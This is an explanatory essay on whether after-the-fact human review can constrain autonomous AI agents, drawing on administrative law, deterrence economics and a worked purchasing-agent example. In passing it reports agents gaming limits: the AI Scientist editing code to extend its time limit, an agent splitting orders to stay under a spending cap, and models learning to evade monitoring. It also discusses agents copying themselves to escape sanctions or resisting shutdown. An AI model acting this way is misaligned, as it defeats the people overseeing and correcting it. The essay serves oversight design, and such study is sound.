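# Can After-the-Fact Human Review Oversee Autonomous AI Agents?

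## What is after-the-fact review, and why is it proposed for AI agents?

In after-the-fact review, a person examines an AI agent's action after it has taken effect and has the power to respond to what they find. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through software tools, with little or no step-by-step instruction. Its deployer is the person or organisation that puts it to work and sets its permissions. Deployers use agents to write and run software, analyse data, edit files, operate websites and spend money. Agents act too quickly and too often for people to approve each action, so much human oversight now happens after the work is done. It is an open question whether such oversight can keep an agent to its task or can only provide an accurate record of what went wrong. Courts have dealt with a version of this question for decades, because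 they too review decisions already made by others, who usually have more expertise.

### How a goal becomes an action

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, describes an agent as a large language model combined with an "action layer". The language model is the kind of AI model behind chatbots, and the action layer gives it access to tools such as a browser, a database or a program that runs code. A user states a goal in ordinary language, the model turns it into a plan, and the action layer carries out the steps. The model may revise the plan when a step fails or turns up something new. The run ends with an output and a trace, which is a log of the steps.

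Suppose a manufacturing firm uses an agent to keep its workshop supplied. The agent can read the stock database, search suppliers' catalogues and pay from a company account, and it may place orders of up to 5,000 euros each without asking. When the database shows that cutting fluid is running low, the agent compares prices, picks a supplier, decides how much to buy and pays. Nobody told it which supplier to use, or whether a discount justifies buying a year's stock at once. Passi and Singh call this delegated discretion, meaning that the firm has handed over both the task and the judgment about how to do it.

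Passi and Singh call the distance from goal to plan to action the goal-plan-execution gap, and things can go wrong at each step. They give the example of the AI Scientist, a 2024 system for automating research, which the company Sakana AI tested with a time limit on each experiment. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments shorter. Similarly, a purchasing agent could split a 9,000-euro order into two orders of 4,500 euros, each within its permission. Passi and Singh expect better agents to fail less often, but not to stop failing. They also point out that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because the people watching it grow complacent.

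### Before, during and after

Passi and Singh divide oversight into three practices according to when they happen. Steering happens before a run. It includes setting boundaries, such as a spending limit or a list of folders the agent may open, and giving guidance, such as background facts or corrections to a draft plan. In the workshop, the 5,000-euro ceiling and a note that the storeroom holds forty drums at most are both steering. Real-time monitoring is watching an agent while it works, with the power to stop it. Post-hoc auditing is essentially after-the-fact review. Once the agent has finished, a person reconstructs what it did and corrects it where necessary.

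Prior approval, meaning a person's consent to a particular action or a defined batch of actions before it takes effect, fits more than one category in this scheme. The firm decides in advance that orders above 5,000 euros need a manager's consent, but the request for consent arrives in the middle of a run, which is why Passi and Singh treat it under monitoring. It deserves its own name because an order awaiting approval does not go out if the manager does nothing, whereas a monitored order goes out unless the monitor intervenes. A reviewer sees the order only after the firm has paid.

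A later review can examine an agent's result or how the agent reached it, and a correct result can come from a faulty method. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory whose scientists were testing agents on routine tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. The agent's figures fell within the permitted margin, so a check of the output alone would have passed them. When the team reviewed the procedure, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent all the others, and that this fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Similarly, a reviewer who sees a fair price on an invoice can't tell whether a purchasing agent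 compared ten suppliers or none.

How people review AI outputs in ordinary jobs is poorly documented. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use agents, notes that researchers consider reviewing outputs key to overseeing any AI system, but that most of their research is conceptual or relies on controlled studies of rather artificial checking tasks.

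For oversight at any of these moments to be effective, Passi and Singh set four conditions:

- **Knowledge:** the overseer understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** the overseer can see and interpret what the agent did, including the intermediate steps.
- **Control:** the overseer can direct and limit the agent, for instance by restricting its tools or its access to data.
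- **Intervention:** the overseer can step in and put things right in time, by pausing the agent, redirecting it or undoing its work.

Intervention depends on the other three conditions, but Passi and Singh found that builders tend to supply it first, since a confirmation button is easier to make than a usable account of what an agent has done. Their framework comes from fieldwork and interviews, and nobody has measured how much each condition contributes. It does help explain why a "cancel order" button is of little use to a purchasing manager who has no way of telling which orders are odd.

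### Why the checking moves to afterwards

After-the-fact review is proposed because agents take too many actions for people to approve each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, makes this argument about agents that carry out longer and more complex chains of actions. It recommends a mixture of approval at chosen points, monitoring, review in batches and help from other AI systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) likewise describes agents that produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. People who face a stream of requests also stop reading them. Anthropic's announcement about its own coding agent, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users approved 97%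 of the permission prompts they saw. The company has since made an automated check the default for most subscribers, and engineers at some of its customers now see the work when it is finished.

The proposal predates the present generation of agents. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, suggested that deployers give users a ledger of the actions an agent has taken. A ledger slows the agent down far less than requiring approval does, so it can cover many more actions. The white paper added that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. In its example, a user asks an agent to buy the ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. A complete ledger would have recorded the purchase, but the user notices it too late to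 get a refund.

Critics focus most on reversal. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, warns that rolling back an agent's work may be impossible when its actions are consequential and irreversible. European law also relies on reversal. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which Bengio and colleagues discuss, requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to "override or reverse the output". This requirement is of little use when a payment has cleared and the supplier refuses returns.

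Mitchell and colleagues object on different grounds, arguing that reviewing outputs misses the kinds of errors AI systems make, so people have to judge an agent's conduct while it is running. But the same paper describes at length how live supervision demands more than people can keep up with, and *Regulating AI Agents* makes a similar point about agents working at superhuman speed. The objection is therefore a reason not to rely on later review alone, but it does not show that live monitoring could replace it, at least with current tools. Deployers who review afterwards often do so because the alternatives cannot cover enough of what agents do, which is weaker support for later review than evidence that it works.

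### When a review is more than a record

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government by the political scientist Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences separates accountability from the "non-committal provision of information". Transparency alone is not enough, because open records do not guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinise them. But the forum need not impose the consequences itself. Many audit offices can only expose waste and suggest improvements, and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

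By this definition, a firm has no accountability if its agent logs every order but nobody reads the log. Having a bookkeeper review the log each month and flag unusual orders helps only if the flags reach someone who can return the goods or change the agent's permissions.

It is less obvious who the actor is. An AI agent can produce an explanation on request, but it has no salary or career to lose. Writing in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual remedies for wayward human agents (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work for AI agents that make decisions people cannot interpret and operate at such speed and scale. Shavit and colleagues want at least one human or legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. In practice, then, a deployer or one of its employees will usually answer for the agent's conduct. That person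 risks becoming a "moral crumple zone", a phrase Passi and Singh borrow for someone who is better placed to absorb the blame for a failure than to prevent it. Punishing a clerk who had no control over the agent's settings would look like accountability but would not change the agent.

A review therefore constrains an agent only if the reviewer finds the faults, someone has the power to respond, and the response alters later conduct or repairs the harm. Say the purchasing agent spends 4,800 euros on filters that do not fit the firm's machines. The reviewer has to notice the mistake, which is not easy from the invoice alone. Someone must then have authority over the supplier account or the agent's settings. That person has to get the money back, or correct the faulty machine list that led to the order so that the agent does not buy the same filters next month. If any of these steps is missing,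 the firm still has a record it could use in a tax inspection or a lawsuit, for example, but the review has not constrained the agent.

The test is stricter than Bovens's definition, which determines whether a relationship counts as accountability; whether it is effective is assessed separately. The test is also compatible with Bovens's point that, although accountability looks backwards, officials who expect a bad verdict often adjust their policies beforehand. A review can therefore change conduct without finding anything. People readily adjust in this way, but it is harder to say whether AI agents do anything comparable.

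### The model of administrative law

In the United States, an agency is an expert body that a legislature creates to deal with a specialised field. It can make rules and decide individual cases. Courts hear challenges to an agency's decisions and can set them aside, but they do not run the agency. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how agencies act and the grounds on which courts may overturn their decisions. The best-known ground is that a decision was "arbitrary and capricious". The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI’s Overconfidence* explains that courts are to reject decisions that rest more on hunches or overconfident opinion than on evidence and careful analysis.

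Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, compares AI systems directly to government agencies. Agencies are hard for legislatures and courts to oversee because they know more about their field than their overseers do, and because they may drift from their public purpose through internal pressure or capture by outside interests. Someone who deploys an AI agent faces much the same problems. The purchasing agent has searched more catalogues than the manager ever will, and it may have come to favour low prices over durable parts.

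Administrative lawyers address the first handicap with procedure. Judges who cannot tell whether an agency decided correctly can still check whether it gave its reasons and considered all the evidence before it. Similarly, a manager who knows nothing about cutting fluid can check whether the agent obtained competing quotes and consulted the machine's specifications. Caputo suggests that overseers might do better with AI than with officials, because researchers can examine a model's internal workings and read the reasoning it writes out as it works. Passi and Singh are much less hopeful about the written reasoning, which they describe as often inaccurate or incomplete in ways that are hard to detect.

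The comparison has limits. Caputo's paper covers only the use of AI systems to help govern AI, and its examples are decisions such as when a company should run a full risk evaluation. Applying the analysis to an agent that buys filters extends it beyond that case. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law does not fit many of the problems AI raises. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) adds that legal scholars who studied the arbitrary-and-capricious test assumed the decision-makers under review were human.

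The model also has the fault that the test is meant to catch. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) observes that current incentives push agencies towards "defensive documentation" in expectation of judicial review, and records written to survive that review may have little to do with how anyone made the decision. Courts are also more independent than most deployers. The manager who reviews the purchasing agent's orders may have chosen the agent and set its limit, so a finding against the agent is partly a finding against the manager. And a court usually reviews a decision because someone with a grievance has brought a case, whereas a supplier that the purchasing agent wrongly passed over will probably never know about the order.

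## How can a later review affect what an agent does now?

Fear that a bad review will hurt their career can restrain an official, but an AI model has no career to protect. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, adds that a model may take a shortcut even when it correctly predicts trouble later, because the trouble falls on other people.

Later review can affect an agent in four ways. The people responsible for the agent may set it up more carefully because they fear the consequences of a bad review. Engineers can learn from the review what to correct in the agent's instructions, permissions or training. The deployer or developer may withdraw the agent. Review can also lead someone to repair the harm, which affects conduct mainly because somebody has to pay for the repair. In each case a person or organisation responds first, and the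 agent's behaviour changes only if they then alter or withdraw the system.

### Can a sanction deter the agent itself?

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tried punishing agents directly. They put ten agents, all running on a Grok model, in a simulated town where the agents could work, vote, steal and attack each other. In one of their studies, victims and witnesses could report an offence from anywhere, and the simulation punished the offender as soon as there was proof. It imposed 57 sanctions, and after 49 of them the same agent offended again. The median time from sanction to next offence was one hour of simulated time. Seven of the other eight sanctions came just before a run ended, which left little time to reoffend.

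A single agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Its instructions were to stir up conflict, and in its written reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict rather than as something to avoid. The result therefore describes little more than one badly behaved character on one model, and the researchers had helped design the protocol they were testing. It does show that punishment had very little effect while the instructions that caused the behaviour stayed in place.

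Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that the law could deter AI agents directly. They think a competent agent with a goal will avoid conduct if the penalty for it sets back that goal, whether or not the agent feels anything. The simulation does not refute this, since being reported did not set back a goal of causing conflict. But the penalty has to reach the agent that did the harm, and agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AI systems, that would hold money and computing power and could lose them in court. They want this because agents will sometimes do harm without telling any human, and holding only humans liable will then not be enough.

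DeBardeleben replies that most deployed systems have no lasting preferences about their own future, and that giving them such preferences could backfire. An agent that wanted to keep its position might hide its defects or resist shutdown. For now, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a sanction after the event has "no demonstrated effect" on an agent's next act. Deterrence therefore has to work on the people and firms behind the agent.

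### What carelessness has to cost

The standard account of deterrence comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of an article from 1968. Becker assumes that people offend when they expect to do better by offending than by spending their time and money in other ways. If they are indifferent to risk, only the chance of punishment multiplied by its size matters. In after-the-fact review that chance has two parts: the chance q that anyone reviews the action, and the chance d that the review detects the fault. If S is the sanction and G is the gain, misconduct does not pay when

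q × d × S > G.

Suppose a firm gains 100 euros from misconduct, and reviewers examine 5% of actions and detect 60% of the faults in them. The firm has a 3% chance of being caught, so the sanction must exceed 100 ÷ 0.03, or about 3,333 euros, to make the misconduct unprofitable on average. All figures in this section are illustrative.

False accusations raise the sanction needed to deter misconduct. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of enforcement, explain that deterrence depends on the difference between the penalty a firm expects if it misbehaves and the penalty it expects if it behaves. If reviewers detect 60% of misconduct but also wrongly fault 10% of the sound actions they examine, misbehaving raises the chance of a sanction by only 50 percentage points, and the sanction must exceed 4,000 euros to deter it.

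Deployers seldom set out to misbehave, however. They usually gain by saving money on precautions, so the economics of accidents fits their situation better than the economics of crime. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes a model in which a firm chooses how much to spend on precautions, and spending more makes an accident less likely. If the firm must pay for all the harm it causes, it will choose the level of care that minimizes the combined cost of precautions and expected harm.

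Suppose the workshop's purchasing agent sometimes cancels orders after a small supplier has begun making the parts, which costs the supplier 2,000 euros each time. An extra check would cost the firm 50 euros a month and cut the monthly chance of such a cancellation from 5% to 1%. The check would prevent 80 euros of expected harm a month, so it is worth its cost. But if suppliers recover their losses only one time in ten, the firm saves just 8 euros a month and has no financial reason to add the check. Shavell's remedy is to set damages equal to the harm divided by the chance of liability, which gives 20,000 euros here.

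That remedy works only on someone who can pay. Polinsky and Shavell advise fining the principal when the agent cannot afford the fine, because otherwise part of it goes unpaid. They discuss human employees and contractors, but an AI agent with no assets is an extreme case of the same problem. Small deployers may also be unable to pay. One response is to penalise a dangerous practice before it does damage, as when an inspector fines a firm for a substandard chemical tank that has not leaked. Such a fine can be lower than damages for a spill, since most substandard tanks never leak. A regulator could similarly fine a deployer for giving an agent too large a spending limit.

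Regulators do hold organisations responsible for what their systems do. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* how the Dutch tax authority's automated scoring system wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected the argument. Reed and colleagues also find that regulators struggle to justify heavy penalties for isolated failures, especially when the firm followed official guidance. The sanction may therefore be much smaller than Becker's condition requires.

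Liability can even discourage review, because a firm that monitors its agent closely produces evidence against itself. Reed and colleagues expect firms to prefer to monitor little, so that they can plead ignorance. Polinsky and Shavell propose, as a partial answer, charging firms that report their own violations slightly less than the penalty they would otherwise expect. Firms then save money by reporting, and deterrence hardly weakens. But a firm that has avoided looking for violations has none to report, so a regulator would also have to require monitoring.

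This is one reason to combine liability with rules set in advance. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. The deployer of an AI agent usually knows more than a regulator about how it uses the agent, which favours liability. But a supplier that never learns of a lost order will not sue, which favours rules. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concludes that using both is generally better, because regulators know too little about risks and injurers too often escape paying. All of this describes firms that weigh costs and benefits, and field studies of audits are a better guide to how real institutions respond.

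### One correction can reach every copy

Correction works whether or not anyone fears a penalty. When a reviewer finds that the purchasing agent has bought filters that do not fit, the firm can correct the list of machines, tell the agent to match part numbers before it pays, or lower its spending limit. If the fault lies in the model, the developer can retrain it. A deployer that rents its model from another company can usually change only its own setup and must persuade the developer to fix the model.

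Changing an agent's standing instructions changes every later run, and a retrained model reaches every deployer that adopts the new version. By contrast, a manager who teaches one human buyer to match part numbers changes only that buyer, and reversing one official's decision changes what colleagues do only if they hear of the ruling, accept it and remember it. Caputo makes the related point that people can often fix a problem in an algorithm in ways that might not be possible with a person. This is the best reason to think that later review could do more for AI agents than it does for officials.

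But a correction may not work if the diagnosis behind it is wrong. Reed and colleagues warn that an agent's response to a given situation is hard to predict or reproduce, so a single breach is weak evidence of whether the same service will go wrong in the same way again. Engineers may then fix something that did not cause the fault. A mistaken correction also affects every copy of the model. If a developer trained the model to refuse any part without an exact catalogue match, it could block valid orders in every workshop that uses the model.

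Reed and colleagues note that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, may also encourage agents to find ways around monitoring. If developers penalise only the faults that reviewers find, the model may learn either to avoid those faults or to commit faults that reviewers miss.

The need to correct faults is also a reason to review more actions than deterrence alone requires. Becker's reasoning suggests that reviewing fewer actions and punishing more heavily can deter faults at lower cost. For example, halving the share of actions reviewed from 5% to 2.5% and doubling the sanction leaves the expected penalty unchanged. But reviewers then find half as many faults, which leaves more of them uncorrected.

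### How many actions must a reviewer check?

Deterrence depends on the chance of catching each fault, whereas correction can begin once a reviewer has found one example. Let r be the share of actions that are faulty. An action picked at random then has a chance of r × d of being faulty and of the reviewer noticing. The chance that n such actions in a row reveal nothing is (1 − rd)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one fault is

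1 − (1 − rd)ⁿ.

Suppose the purchasing agent now serves a large group of workshops and takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 0.1%, or ten, are faulty. A reviewer who recognizes 60% of the faulty actions they check has about a 45% chance of finding at least one fault by checking 1,000 actions. To have a 95% chance, the reviewer would need to check about 5,000 actions, which takes five days at 1,000 a day.

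However, each fault that reviewers find reveals only one cause. If the ten daily faults have ten unrelated causes, checking 5,000 actions gives reviewers only about a 26% chance of catching any particular cause.

The formula also assumes that faults are scattered at random, but an agent's faults may well be correlated. Perhaps the agent goes wrong on only one day in a hundred, when a big supplier reorganises its catalogue, and 10% of its actions that day are faulty. The average fault rate is still 0.1%, but a reviewer who checks 1,000 actions from one randomly chosen day has about a 1% chance of finding a fault, because the other 99 days contain none. Checking ten actions from each of the hundred days raises the chance to about 65%, though the reviewer may find the fault weeks after it happened.

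Hidden faults are a bigger problem for the calculation. A detection rate of 60% could mean that reviewers miss four faults in ten by chance, or that they always catch some kinds and never catch others. The formula gives 45% in both cases. But reviewers who cannot recognise a wrong filter from an invoice will not find one by reading 50,000 invoices. A larger sample also will not expose an order that the agent split in two to stay under its limit if reviewers look at each half separately. Reviewers cannot sample an action that is missing from the log.

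### What a week's delay costs

The agent keeps working while the reviewer looks for a fault. Suppose the agent takes ten bad actions a day, finding the fault takes five days, and diagnosing and correcting it takes two more. By then the agent has taken 70 bad actions. If the firm can undo 90% of them, seven are permanent. In general, the number of permanent bad actions is the number taken per day, times the days before correction, times the share that nobody can undo.

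This assumes that waiting does not make actions harder to undo, but it often does. If suppliers accept returns only within three days, the firm acts too late to return the 40 bad orders from the first four days. It can undo 27 of the remaining 30, which leaves 43 permanent mistakes instead of seven. The calculation also counts every mistake equally, although one irreversible payment may cost more than all the returned orders together. Actions like that are natural candidates for prior approval.

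Faults shared across firms multiply the number of bad actions. Reed and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models and overlapping data may converge on the same behaviour even if the firms using them have no contact. If a hundred firms ran the same agent with the same fault, a week's delay would produce 7,000 bad actions, 700 of them permanent. But the first firm to find a shared fault can warn the rest.

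Taking the agent out of service prevents further bad actions before anyone has worked out a correction. In the example, suspending the agent on the fifth day leaves 50 bad actions instead of 70, but loses two days of its useful work. Polinsky and Shavell, writing about prison terms and driving licences, say that removal is worthwhile as long as the harm it prevents exceeds its cost. Unlike a fine, removal does not need to be harsher when offenders are hard to catch. Reed and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act requires organisations to suspend a high-risk system they are using when they have reason to think a risk may exist.

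Either the deployer or the developer can remove an agent, but a removal by the developer can affect many more users. DeBardeleben reports that the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it briefly suspended both models for everyone. The suspension shows how quickly a developer can withdraw a model and how many blameless users may lose access, although it was unrelated to any review of an agent's conduct.

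Removing a single agent can be harder. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that a sanctioned agent could copy itself and get new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company start again under another name. A suspension therefore has to bind whoever issues the credentials. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases maintained by several agents, takes this approach to agents that keep no memory between runs. Its sanctions, which rise from warnings to rate limits to bans, are meant to contain the damage and alert the agent's operator.

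Repairing the harm that remains falls to the deployer, its insurer or anyone else who is liable. How much this affects future conduct depends on who pays. Shavell observes that insurance compensates victims far more cheaply than lawsuits do, since the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar a victim receives. The main case for liability is therefore that it makes people careful. Liability insurance can weaken that effect unless the insurer can see how much care the customer takes and sets the premium to match. To do this for AI agents, an insurer would need to see each agent's permissions and the records of its runs. If the insurer couldn't see them, a fully insured deployer would have little financial reason to shorten the week between a fault and its correction.

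## How closely should a reviewer examine an agent's decision?

A manager who reviews an agent's purchases from last week will find some they would have made differently. Treating every such difference as a fault means remaking the agent's decisions, so the firm gains little from delegating them, but the review cannot correct anything if no difference counts. Administrative lawyers decide how much disagreement matters by applying a standard of review, a rule about how far the reviewer defers to the original decision-maker. American courts use three main standards, depending on the kind of question the government agency answered.

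### Law, facts and judgment

Courts review questions of law most strictly and now decide them afresh. Under *Chevron* (1984), a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was permissible, even if the judges would have read the statute differently. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The majority relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts decide "all relevant questions of law", and reasoned that judges are better than agencies at resolving ambiguity. They thought deference least suitable when the ambiguity concerns the limits of the agency's own power. Judges may still learn from an agency's reading, especially if it is careful and consistent over time, but it does not bind them.

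Sometimes a statute is best read as leaving a choice to the agency, for instance by telling it to regulate where "appropriate". The court then decides how far that choice extends and checks that the agency reasoned properly within those limits.

Findings of fact get more deference. After a formal hearing, a court asks whether "substantial evidence" supports the finding, meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as enough. In *Universal Camera v. NLRB* (1951), the National Labor Relations Board had found that a company fired an employee for testifying at a Board hearing, although the examiner who heard the witnesses had concluded otherwise. The Supreme Court held that a reviewing court must weigh the whole record, including the examiner's report, instead of looking only for evidence on the Board's side. But the court may not replace a reasonable finding with one it prefers.

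Judges review an agency's choice of policy under the arbitrary-and-capricious test. They ask whether the agency considered the relevant factors and drew a rational connection between the facts and its choice.

### The airbag case

The leading example is the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the US Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts, known as passive restraints because they protect people who don't buckle up. The department's road safety agency expected airbags in 60% of new cars and estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. But by 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them off. The agency decided that it could no longer count on much extra safety for a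 cost of about $1 billion, so it rescinded the whole requirement, and insurers sued.

The justices listed four faults that would normally make a rule arbitrary:

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
- Its explanation ran counter to the evidence before it.
- Its decision was so implausible that neither a difference of view nor expertise could account for it.

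The agency had clearly committed the second fault on airbags, and all nine justices agreed that the rescission could not stand. The agency objected only to detachable belts and still believed that airbags worked. The obvious response was to stop accepting detachable belts and require airbags, but the agency did not discuss that option in its published explanation. The carmakers' lawyers offered reasons against airbags in court, but the justices would not consider reasons the agency itself had not given. They did not order the agency to require airbags, and it could still reject them if it could explain why.

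The Supreme Court rejected the agency's decision over this omission because airbags were one of the two devices that the existing rule allowed, and the agency had itself judged them effective. The Court did not require agencies to discuss every alternative anyone could imagine, but this agency could not drop airbags without discussing them.

The justices split five to four over the detachable belts. Surveys had found that belt use more than doubled in cars with automatic belts. The agency discounted the surveys because the buyers were not typical and the cars would not start with the belt undone. The majority accepted this as a matter for experts but faulted the agency for overlooking inertia, since an automatic belt, unlike a manual one, works without anyone fastening it and keeps working until someone detaches it. The other four justices thought the agency's explanation was adequate. Judges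 can therefore apply the same standard to the same record and still disagree about whether a decision meets that standard.

The case went back to the agency. According to a later Department of Justice brief, the government then adopted a new rule requiring passive restraints in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986.

### Changes of position, and Canada's single standard

In *State Farm* the agency had also reversed its policy, and the justices held that an agency must explain a change of course. They returned to this duty in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), reprinted at length in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Summer 2025 Fourth Edition Update Memo* (2025), a supplement to a law casebook. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had told e-cigarette makers that they would not need any specific kind of study to get permission to sell. Then, in an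 internal memo of July 2021, the FDA called it a "fatal flaw" if an application had neither a randomised trial nor a study that followed users over time. Weeks later it refused the flavoured products of two companies that had relied mainly on a review of published research. An appeals court held that the agency had misled them.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It first asks whether the agency changed an existing policy. If so, it asks whether the agency showed that it knew this and gave good reasons. The agency must also take account of people who relied on the old policy, but it need not prove that the new one is better. The FDA won on the first question because its guidance on evidence had been too vague to commit it to anything. This is awkward for anyone designing a review, since it rewards decision-makers for being vague about what they will do.

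The justices also accepted the FDA's statement that the memo had played no part in its decisions. Courts presume that officials act properly, and the companies had not made the "strong showing of bad faith" needed to overcome that presumption. The FDA had also urged companies to submit marketing plans and then declined to evaluate them. Whether that omission was harmless remained an open question, and SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* reports that the appeals court had used the wrong test to decide it.

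In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada held that courts should presume a deferential standard, reasonableness, when they review a government agency's decision, even on the meaning of the agency's own statute. Courts still decide some matters afresh, such as constitutional questions and disputes over the boundary between two agencies' powers. Otherwise they begin with the agency's reasons and ask whether these are coherent and whether the law and the facts can support the result. The more a decision affects someone's life, the stronger the justification the agency's reasons must provide.

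A court can overturn an agency's decision even under a deferential standard. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to two Russian spies, and an official cancelled his citizenship under an exception for children of a foreign government's employees. The Supreme Court of Canada found the decision unreasonable because the official had ignored strong signs in the statute and related law that the exception covered only families with diplomatic immunity.

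### How hard a look?

American lawyers disagree about how demanding the arbitrary-and-capricious test should be. Under the demanding version, called "hard look" review, the agency must show that it examined the relevant factors, compared the main options and answered serious objections. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), for example, an appeals court struck down a rule about shareholders' nominations to company boards partly because the SEC, the financial regulator, had not chosen between competing estimates of the rule's effects.

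Gersen and Vermeule (2016), in *Thin Rationality Review*, argue that this asks for a kind of rationality that real agencies, with limited time, money and information, cannot achieve. When nobody can predict how markets will respond to a rule, an agency may sensibly choose a policy without comparing it with every feasible alternative. Experts also know things that they cannot explain to a generalist judge without distortion. Under thin review, an agency must still have reasons, but these can include reasons for deciding on incomplete grounds, such as the cost of further research.

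Some decisions fail even this test. In *Judulang v. Holder* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected an immigration appeals board policy that based eligibility for relief from deportation on a comparison of two parts of the statute, because the comparison had nothing to do with whether a person ought to stay. By contrast, in *Baltimore Gas* (1983), the Court let nuclear regulators assume, when licensing power plants, that permanent storage of certain wastes would have no significant environmental effect. It said courts should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

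Gersen and Vermeule also claim that courts already practice thin review. Agencies won 92% of 64 arbitrariness challenges that the Supreme Court decided between its 1982 term and their article. Agencies won less often in appeals courts, where one study of two agencies put their success rate at 64%. The Regulatory Review's *Nothing to See Here, Move Along* (2025) cites the leading casebook on drug regulation, which reports that no company has ever persuaded a court to reverse the FDA's refusal to approve a new drug.

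Win rates are weak evidence of how strict a test is, as Gersen and Vermeule acknowledge. Agencies that expect strict review may prepare their decisions more carefully and so win just as often, and government lawyers may take only strong cases to the Supreme Court. The count also predates *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), which the Yale Journal on Regulation memo summarises. The Environmental Protection Agency had imposed one air-pollution plan on 23 states, and commenters asked whether its cost calculations would hold if some states dropped out. The agency added a clause keeping the plan in force for the remaining states. Five justices held that the clause did not answer the objection, while four replied that nobody had shown the limits would have been different. The majority's review was closer to a hard look than to thin review, although the Court ruled unanimously for the FDA a year later.

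The legal scholar David Zaring, whom Gersen and Vermeule cite, combined earlier studies with new data and found that agencies won about 70% of the time whichever standard the courts applied. How the cases were selected may explain some of this, but the finding suggests that a firm will gain little from giving its reviewers a carefully worded standard unless the wording changes what they look at.

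### One order under three tests

The three standards suggest reviewing an AI agent's decision in three parts, each of which requires different material. The reviewer decides afresh whether the agent stayed within its authority, checks its reading of the facts against the evidence, and asks only whether its choice of method was reasonable.

Suppose the workshop's purchasing agent buys 30 drums of cutting fluid at 160 euros each from a supplier the firm has never used. The drums cost 4,800 euros, and delivery adds 400. The firm's instructions do not say whether its 5,000-euro limit includes delivery.

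Whether the agent had authority depends on what the firm meant by its limit. Under a *Chevron*-style rule, the manager would have to accept the agent's reading that the limit covers only the goods, because the wording permits it. The agent could widen its own powers wherever the firm had written carelessly. Under the *Loper Bright* approach, the manager interprets the limit independently. If the firm set it to cap its loss from one unapproved transaction, delivery counts, and the agent exceeded its authority by 200 euros even if the purchase was a good one.

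The agent ordered 30 drums because it estimated, from last month's figures, that the workshop uses ten a month. But a leak that month had forced the staff to refill a tank. In the previous eleven months, the workshop used an average of five drums a month. At that rate, the order will last six months rather than three. A manager who read only the evidence the agent cited might find the estimate well supported. Under *Universal Camera*, the manager would also consider the other eleven months, and the estimate would then look unreasonable unless the agent had grounds to expect another leak. If the agent had estimated six drums a month, the manager should let the estimate stand even if they would have said five.

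The choice of supplier is a matter of method. The agent rejected the firm's usual supplier because standard delivery would have taken too long, but it never checked the express delivery listed in the same catalogue. This closely resembles the airbag mistake, because the firm had already approved the supplier and the agent's objection applied to only one of its delivery options. A thin reviewer and a hard-look reviewer could both fault the agent for that, but they would differ over the rest of the search. The hard-look reviewer would want the agent to have compared the fluid's shelf life and the new supplier's reliability with the alternatives, while the thin reviewer might accept three quotes as enough for an order of this size.

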